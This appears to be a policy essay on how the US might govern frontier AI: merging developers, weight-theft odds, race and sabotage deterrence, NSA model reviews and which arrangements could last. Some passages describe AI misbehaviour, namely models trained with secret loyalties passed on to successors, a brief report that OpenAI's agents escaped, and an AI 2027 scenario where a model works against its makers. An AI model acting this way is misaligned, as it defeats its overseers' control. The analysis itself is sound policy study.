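Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from than any one of several separate projects. It would have more money for security and access to the government's best protection, and the country would have fewer systems to defend. But a single project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

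Suppose, for illustration, that three projects each independently have a 10% chance of losing their weights to theft over some period. The chance that all three keep their weights is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one theft is 27.1%. By this measure, a single project would be safer only if its own risk was below 27.1%. A single project with a 20% risk, twice that of each of the three, would still be safer.

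These risks are probably not independent, though. Developers rely on some of the same cloud companies, chips and software, so a single flaw could expose several of them. If any thief who could steal from one developer could also steal from the others, the chance of at least one theft would be only 10%, and a single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that. Developers are also unlikely to be equally secure. With risks of 5%, 5% and 30%, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 37%, mostly because of the weakest company. A government could lower that figure a lot by making the weakest company improve its security.

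A theft from a merged project would probably also do more damage, because the stolen model may be well ahead of anyone else's. If a thief instead stole a model from one of three similar companies, the other two could roughly match it. If a theft from the merged project did twice as much damage, its risk of theft would have to be below about 13.6% for the merger to reduce the expected harm.

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have even more reason to steal them after a merger. They see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects, though they say they are not security experts. Memorandum 11 has since required agencies to help several willing companies strengthen their data centres. If that help works, security will no longer be one of the better arguments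 for a merger.

### Whether a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race with China to build superintelligence also make that race self-defeating. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed countries. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

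If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it succeeded. Good security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the research, China could keep up, and if they could not, China would have more reason to use force. Concentrating the work in one place would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

The project might also lose control of what it built. A country could get decisively ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, because otherwise its rivals would catch up. Improvement that fast would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the controls worked, a project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States, because the few people in charge would have a system capable of defeating foreign armies and could use it against opponents at home.

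Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with the following payoffs, shown here for one of the two countries:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
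| The country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The country races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification could sustain an agreement. Each country could watch for the other's giant data centres from outside, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

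The best reply is that a government might value racing alone at more than 2. If it thought it could control superintelligence and avoid being attacked, it might put the value at 9.5. It would then hold back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. At any value above 10, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage vary, which seems better than fixing it in advance.

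Officials may also accept a large risk if they think the alternative is worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the American government would build superintelligence if it saw a 10% chance of losing control by doing so and a 20% chance that China would build it otherwise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The case for restraint therefore depends on each government believing that the race is very dangerous and that its rival thinks so too.

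Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They assume that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI development. But companies also train their commercial models in giant data centres, and the next model they plan to sell may be one that a treaty would forbid. Limiting the size of every training run would avoid arguments about what each run is for, but it would also restrict ordinary products.

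Their argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. As they acknowledge, it does not show that a country should give up trying to stay ahead in AI more generally.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share the fear that superintelligence could upset the balance of power, but they rely more on threats than on trust. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state knows that its rivals would sabotage any attempt to dominate them with AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises the methods of sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

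MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name fully autonomous AI research as one activity that would justify sabotage. States would discuss such limits in advance, start with milder sabotage as a warning and gradually agree on inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rival states would accept a voluntary halt unless those states could detect and stop violations, so they see deterrence as a route to the kind of agreement Katzke and Futerman want.

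Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could get decisively ahead, since the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous research could turn a small lead into a very large one. David Abecassis objects that this could happen within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years.

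Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the most difficult objection, which is that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so the threat of destruction gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still make the state spend money on defences and might steer it towards less risky methods. That would slow the race, which is a much weaker result than preventing it.

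Deterrence is a reason to avoid a secret, heavily protected national project, because a rival that cannot see inside may assume the worst and attack early. Several commercial developers would be harder to destroy at once, but a foreign government would have to watch all of them and could mistake one company's training run for a national bid for dominance. Deterrence is therefore a reason to keep projects visible, whether there is one or several.

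### Who could abuse the power

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind it. It would probably work more closely with the president, too. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's design, but these would be easier to undo than competitive pressure.

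The paper lists several ways its case against a single project could be wrong. Adequate security might be possible only in a single project, or regulation might fail to slow down several companies. China might not speed up in response to a merger, which would leave the United States with a longer lead. Somebody might design a single project that could not be abused. The paper also puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably care more about racing than about concentrated power.

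Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Coup leaders and dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI that outperforms the best human experts could replace those people. A leader could have an AI workforce that openly obeys only them. A developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which they would pass on when they helped build their successors. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. A group attempting a coup might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

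The danger and the useful safeguards depend on who is trying to seize power:

| Who | Most likely method | Useful safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state or senior officers | Military or government AI that obeys one person | Command divided among several people; AI that refuses unlawful orders; several suppliers; oversight by legislators and courts | Leaders can demand exceptions in a crisis |
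| Head of a developer | Secret loyalties in models that the state then buys | Outside audits of the model, its training data and code; rival developers' models that monitor it; government oversight of weapons research | Auditors may have much weaker AI than the developer |
| A few insiders | Secret use of models without safeguards, or tampering with training | Logs of internal use; approval by more than one person; separate teams for each stage of training; regular checks that nobody has altered the weights; protection for whistleblowers | Senior staff may control the security system |

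A head of state has the easiest route to seizing power because the armed forces already take orders from that office. The head of a company first has to get compromised models into the armed forces or secretly build weapons. Insiders without much authority are the easiest to stop with ordinary security measures. Forethought worries more about senior executives, who may have the access to get around those measures.

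Forethought hopes that contracts will restrain governments, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself. Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work shows that such terms may do little to protect a supplier. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier may also risk exclusion if it trains its AI, without the Pentagon's agreement, to refuse unlawful orders. Congress could solve this by passing a law that requires AI to refuse them.

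The Pentagon uses several suppliers, which fits another of Forethought's recommendations. Having several would offer little protection if they all used the same developer's AI to design their systems, because a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to all of those systems.

A merger would weaken several of these safeguards. No outside auditor would have AI as capable as the project's own, and no rival's models could monitor the project's models. The armed forces would depend on a single supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used. Forethought therefore advises against a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a merger goes ahead, Forethought recommends that several companies sell access to the project's models and that legislators, courts and ideally allied governments oversee the project.

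A later note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), gives the strongest reason to prefer a government project. If AI improved fast enough, the first project to match human abilities might become powerful enough to act as the world's government in practice. A company would be badly suited to that role because its chief executive might become a dictator, and even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would hold the power.

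In that case the note would favour a project run by a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so none could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. The note does not claim such a project would be best overall. According to the note, a private company is the least likely to gain this much power, because its own government could step in first.

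Governments could also try to stop any project from getting so far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Buying these weights would help competitors keep up, but each would then have another set to protect from thieves.

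## Conditions that favour each arrangement, and combinations that could last

Whether the United States ever merges its AI developers or adopts one of the milder arrangements will probably depend less on arguments about safety than on events, such as a war, a theft or a model that frightens officials. In June 2026 The Cairo Review predicted which events would matter, and later events have already tested some of those predictions.

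### Three stages, out of order

In the article's account, soft nationalisation has three stages. The first is visibility, through reports and evaluations. The second is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over some training runs, releases and users. The third is operational integration, which brings classified development work, dependence on defence contracts and priority access to chips and power. Seizing a company becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

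Washington has not followed that sequence. Defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude in 2024, which belongs to the third stage, but the second stage did not arrive until June 2026, when a government directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. Visibility has meanwhile declined. In 2023 a Biden executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large clusters. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and the federal scheme that replaced it is voluntary.

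A country that ties its developers to the military before it requires them to report on training runs will have strong state control that hardly anyone outside the security agencies can examine. A developer's report can go to Congress and regulators, and the public can see a summary, but only people with clearance can read a classified contract.

### What would trigger more control

The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington towards full integration or beyond it. One is a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, especially if its developer admits that general release would be unsafe. Anthropic said this of Mythos in April. A few weeks later, Axios reported that the White House, which had spent its first year dismantling AI safety rules, was preparing to become a gatekeeper, and that the leading companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.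 In June, a US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

Who gains from a threshold like this probably depends on the skill involved. The NSA became involved with a model that was good at hacking because hacking is part of its own work. A model that could design pathogens would also involve health authorities, and one that put millions of people out of work would hardly involve the intelligence agencies at all.

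Officials may also lose sight of what developers are doing, for example by learning of a major training run too late. They experienced something like this over the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped. In August lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The risk of losing sight of developers is a better argument for civilian oversight than for military control, because a duty to report would address it directly.

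The third trigger is military dependence. Once commanders rely on a model, the state will demand assured access and the right to override its supplier. In April a source told Axios that use of Mythos was spreading within the Pentagon despite the blacklist. Memorandum 11 set out that demand in June.

The last trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its armed forces in a way that threatens the American lead. Nothing on that scale has happened. Of all the triggers, a shock would most favour a closed state project, because the government can address its other worries largely through contracts and reporting rules.

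Developer self-restraint does best when none of these events occurs and the leading companies are far enough ahead that they can pause. Civilian oversight would gain most from an event that harmed the public, such as an AI attack that shut down hospitals, at a time when a legislature had the votes to act. It would also need the president, who can respond the same evening, to be patient during the months Congress takes to act.

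### What holds the state back

Private capital gives developers some independence. Anthropic's share offering in November raised more than 400 times the maximum value of its old Pentagon contract, so the company does not need defence work. But a large commercial business gives the government something to threaten. In June Anthropic made new promises to the government after less than three weeks without its best product. Private capital therefore protects a developer better from the Pentagon as a customer than from the Commerce Department as a regulator. Courts can undo a punishment, as one did with part of Anthropic's, but this usually takes months.

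Legislation could strengthen or weaken civilian oversight. The law firm Pillsbury notes that states such as New York and California keep passing laws on frontier models, while a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress overrode state laws but created only a weak federal framework, civilian oversight would decline. Some developers also want federal rules. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that no company can match the government's classified intelligence, secure computing, or expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Security agencies hold much of this capability, so federal rules would not necessarily bring civilian control.

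Foreign customers can also restrain Washington, because they can switch to Chinese open-weight models that no American official can withdraw. Other governments are responding by getting more involved in AI. Kalash points to reports that India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support, and to Gulf states building AI with their sovereign wealth funds. Distrust of Washington may therefore reduce American control over other countries' AI without reducing state control overall.

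Open-weight models limit how long any gatekeeper can keep a capability from the public. Grogan argues that they can also strengthen a state, because a developer's refusal matters less to an army that has a good enough free model.

### The path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how a government could take control of frontier AI almost entirely through contracts. It follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. The main steps compare with real events like this:

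| Date in the scenario | What happens | What the government gains | Nearest real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model | Military and intelligence staff on the company's security team | Memorandum 11 offers developers help with security and staff vetting |
| May 2027 | Officials worry that staff will leak research secrets | A contract term requiring security clearances; some foreigners and safety sympathisers lose their roles | In June 2026 a directive locks Anthropic's foreign staff out of two models |
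| August 2027 | The White House realises how fast AI is improving itself | A plan to take rivals' data centres under the Defense Production Act | In February 2026 the Pentagon threatens Anthropic with the Act, to change its terms |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks evidence that a model may be working against its makers | A joint committee of officials and executives that manages the company | None; the White House Accord leaves oversight to company boards |

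The story then has two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. According to a footnote, this works only because the rival companies' leaders bring no lawsuits and accept token payments in return for places in the merged project. A real president could not count on such cooperation, since Anthropic answered a much smaller demand with two lawsuits.

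FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the scenario with events up to April. The company, which had contributed to the scenario's forecasts, found many parallels, including the defence contracts, the threat to use the Act and Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public. It cautioned that a story is hard to score for accuracy, and noted that China had played a much smaller part than in the scenario.

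A more important difference for control is OpenBrain's lead. It is so far ahead that whoever manages it manages frontier AI in America, whereas the real Pentagon can choose among eight suppliers.

A regulator whose powers begin at release could not examine the best models if developers stopped selling them. The scenario's example of this is quite realistic. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI institute before deployment, but the agreement counted only external deployment, so British officials never saw the models that OpenBrain kept for its own research. The European Commission has a similar problem because its rules do not apply during testing.

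AI Futures Project recommends neither of the scenario's endings. Its proposed plan, *AI 2040*, is nearly the opposite of a secret national project. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

### Signs to watch

The early steps in the scenario would be easy to miss, because a contract amendment attracts less attention than a law or a purchase. These signs would show which arrangement was gaining ground:

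| Arrangement | Signs that it is gaining ground | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer self-restraint | Companies delay models without an incident or an order; outside auditors publish findings that embarrass the company | Anthropic has delayed a training run; signatories of the Accord have until 31 December to hire auditors |
| Civilian oversight | A public body orders a fix or recall and defends it in court; CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets its own statute | The European Commission is preparing its first cases; CAISI still has no statute |
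| Security and military integration | Agencies review more kinds of model; defence provides a growing share of a developer's income; military and public versions drift apart | Eight suppliers serve classified networks; the review framework is secret |
| Closed state control | Developers stop selling their best models; officials allocate chips; ordinary research jobs require clearances; companies stop going to court | Memorandum 11 orders a plan for high-security government computing sites; private companies still run the frontier projects |

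The table leaves out government shareholdings because ownership is a poor guide to control. A widening gap between the models developers use internally and those they sell would be much more worrying than a government stake, and much harder for outsiders to measure.

The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and interprets this language as early contingency planning. That seems right, since a government that intended to act soon would be working on the compensation, intellectual property and antitrust questions that a takeover would raise.

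### One model, a hospital and an army

The arrangements can coexist if they control different decisions. Suppose a developer finishes a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The developer's own tests show that the model has crossed the company's danger threshold, so the company adds filters against misuse. It then asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides that it is, and officials examine the model for up to 30 days.

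Next, the developer and the government choose the early users. Under the White House order of June, officials should help operators such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A rural hospital could gain a lot from such a model because it has old software and few engineers. The Pentagon wants the same model on its own networks, for all lawful uses and with no one able to switch it off.

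Under the American rules of 2026, the decisions fall like this:

| Decision | Hospital's version | Military's version | Can all the claims hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Developer | Developer, or the government if it customises the model | Yes |
| Release | Developer, after a voluntary review; officials may try to stop it with export controls | Developer agrees to sell; the Pentagon decides when to use it | Yes, unless officials want the military to have it alone for longer |
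| Choose who gets access | Developer and government together | Pentagon | Only while they agree on the list |
| Set permitted uses | Developer, within the law | The law, and any exceptions in the contract | Not if the developer insists on a limit that the Pentagon rejects |
| Modify or withdraw | Developer | Developer proposes changes; the Pentagon must approve them | Only if there are two copies |
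| Disclose flaws that the model finds | Hospital needs a repair | The NSA may want to keep a flaw secret | No |
| Own | Private shareholders | Private shareholders | Yes |

Suppose a researcher finds a way past the filters, and the developer wants to update every copy that night. It can update the hospital's copy, but Memorandum 11 requires federal approval before it updates the military's. If the hospital and the military shared one copy, the developer and the Pentagon would both claim final authority over it.

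Two copies solve that problem but create a smaller one, because attackers who study the hospital's update may learn what was wrong with the version the army is still using. Approval of urgent repairs would therefore have to take hours, not weeks.

Giving each side a separate copy of the model does not resolve the conflict over disclosing software flaws. If the model finds a flaw in a program that runs both the hospital's scanners and a foreign ministry's network, the hospital needs the manufacturer to repair it, but the NSA may want to use it to break into the ministry's network. The NSA can do so only while the flaw remains unrepaired there, and keeping it secret from the manufacturer leaves the hospital vulnerable too. The June order puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA and others, but does not settle what happens if the NSA objects.

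If the developer would never permit a use and the Pentagon wants it permitted whenever the law allows, there is no middle position for them to settle on. They can agree on an exception in advance, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did for surveillance, or the developer can decline the sale.

### Secret tests and public decisions

Even if the benchmark has to stay secret, the public cannot judge a review whose standards, length and results are secret too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish its review framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview that bigger companies got.

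Michelle De Mooy, writing in Tech Policy Press, proposes a rough public threshold. It follows old export rules, which published encryption limits in bits while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy would also set a maximum length for each review. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Every review would end in one of five outcomes, from "proceed" to a restriction under a named law, with a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

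This would protect developers well against delay. It would do less for the public, because yearly figures cannot show whether the NSA judged a particular model correctly. The deadline might also lead officials who had found something alarming but could not yet prove it to impose an export order on the last day as a precaution. And if the White House adopted these rules without a statute, it could drop them just as easily.

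### Limits that commanders can rely on

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about timing. A commander can plan around a limit known before a system arrives, but not one that a supplier might impose during an operation. Developers could therefore keep the right to refuse a sale or withhold the next version, but give up any power over the copy already in use. Contracts could also include a handover period, which would formalise Anthropic's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

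A handover period would give commanders less security than it seems to, because models become outdated quickly. If open-weight models stay about six months behind in cyber capability, a military copy that is never updated will be no better at hacking than a free download after those six months. The developer would therefore keep a good deal of leverage through updates, even without a remote switch, and the Pentagon would know it. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, however, a developer that relied on this leverage could still face exclusion.

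Congress could remove much of the problem by writing the most important limits into law for every supplier. Such a law would cover only the uses legislators had foreseen, and officials would often interpret it in secret. It would still help developers, because a company that asked for nothing beyond the law would no longer stand out.

### When the examiner is also a customer

The NSA has more roles in frontier AI than any other American agency. Its director decides which models are covered and, under Memorandum 11, helps write standard testing methods for national security AI. Its AI Security Center helps protect developers from theft. According to a Financial Times report summarised in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the agency was also using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, and about half a dozen Anthropic engineers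 worked inside the agency to adapt the model for particular uses. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic exempted this work.

An examiner that wants to use the model has reasons to be too strict and too lenient. The NSA could delay a release to keep a hacking tool to itself for longer, or approve a model too easily because it relies on the supplier. It could also spend the review collecting flaws in other people's software. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of this. But Semafor's *View* suggests that the reviews are valuable mainly because they give the government a head start, which could help it with offensive hacking as well as defence. If so, the government's interest as a customer is a large part of the reason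 for the reviews.

A government customer does not always get the access it wants. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that June's restrictions on Anthropic also cut off parts of the NSA. Rivalry between agencies provides some protection, although nobody designed it to.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more deliberate remedy. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models, and the civilian standards institute would publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres do not depend on developers' money because their agreements restrict outside work, and they already have secure sites and technical staff. Adding another assessor would take extra time, as the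 paper acknowledges.

Its weakness is that the centres would be independent of the developers but not of the customer, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Even so, a congressional committee could compare a second written opinion with the NSA's.

CAISI would be more independent, because the Commerce Department has no hackers of its own, and it had a head start in testing models. But it is a weak counterweight, because its own government can easily silence it. In the spring, CAISI took down a web page announcing test agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Lawfare cites a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to White House "sensitivity". De Mooy writes that after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

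A narrower rule would bar the NSA from using a model in operations until its review was over. The June order already provides for restrictions on use during early access, so this would need no new law. Outsiders could not check whether the agency complied, but the developer might be able to if it kept the model on its own servers during the review.

### State access and foreign trust

When the American government gets a model a month before anyone else, a foreign bank has to consider what the NSA may have learned about the software they both use. Since June's shutdown, the bank also has to consider whether it will still have access to the model next month. De Mooy raises the same concern about universities and health systems.

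A guaranteed notice period for existing customers would help with the second worry. But it would also keep a dangerous model in use until the period ended, so the government would surely insist on an exception for emergencies, and that exception would have covered June's directive.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested a more ambitious arrangement in which the United States would use its lead to build an international body, perhaps including China, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. An article in The Cairo Review supports the idea and proposes starting with a short agenda, including evaluating dangerous capabilities, giving notice before risky models are released, protecting weights and reporting incidents. If several governments saw the same test results, allies would have less reason to suspect that the NSA was withholding the important ones. As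 the article acknowledges, sharing a model like Mythos with China, even for defence, would be close to impossible in American politics. A body limited to allies is more realistic, but it would not reassure Beijing.

### Which mixtures would last

The current American mixture, in which security agencies review models voluntarily and developers otherwise govern themselves, is probably the least stable arrangement. It works only while both sides agree. The framework provides no way to settle a dispute over a release, so officials use whatever powers they already have, which makes it harder for the next developer to refuse a voluntary request. The Cairo Review expects gaps like this to create pressure for new powers. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in June how extensive a system a voluntary order had already set up. Without new legislation, control will most likely shift gradually to the security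 agencies, which have the staff, the secure computers and a use for the models.

Congress is the most likely source of a change in direction. Even without the votes to override a veto, the new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and attach conditions to the defence spending that any president needs.

Self-restraint on its own would probably last only until a rival caught up or a serious incident led the state to intervene. An attack on a hospital would strengthen the case for a regulator, while an attack on a military network would strengthen the case for the NSA.

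An arrangement in which several private suppliers work closely with the military could last much longer. According to the Cairo Review, the United States is heading this way, with developers that resemble defence contractors. Unlike most defence contractors, AI developers earn most of their money from other customers, so they have a reason to keep selling to the public and could survive losing a military contract. The arrangement would become unstable if one developer pulled far ahead. The Pentagon would then depend on a single supplier, and officials would have the same reasons as the officials in *AI 2027* to put themselves on its management committee.

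Dividing authority by model version looks the most durable. A civilian regulator would supervise the models that the public uses, the military would control its own copies under limits set by Congress, and developers would train both. Neither side would need the other's consent from day to day, much as with NASA and the spy-satellite agencies. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions of an AI model come from the same training run and share the same weaknesses. The regulator and the military would both want a say in that run, and they would still disagree about which software flaws to disclose. For the division to hold, the regulator would need to see models during training, and someone other than the NSA would have to decide on disclosure.

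Civilian oversight of a closed state project would probably be weak from the start, because the officials in charge could end up supplying what the military ordered, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

China's mix of private developers and strong state direction has been fairly stable so far, but it is drifting towards tighter control. The Cairo Review warns that this control could gradually become excessive, while developers in the United States may keep too much freedom until a crisis forces the government to intervene hastily and on doubtful legal grounds.

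A closed project is harder to reach than any of the other arrangements and would probably be the hardest to leave. Congress opened atomic energy to private companies without breaking up the weapons programme. To undo a merger of AI developers, the government would have to give up its control of the most capable models and divide the chips and staff among new companies. The officials making that decision would have the most to lose from it.
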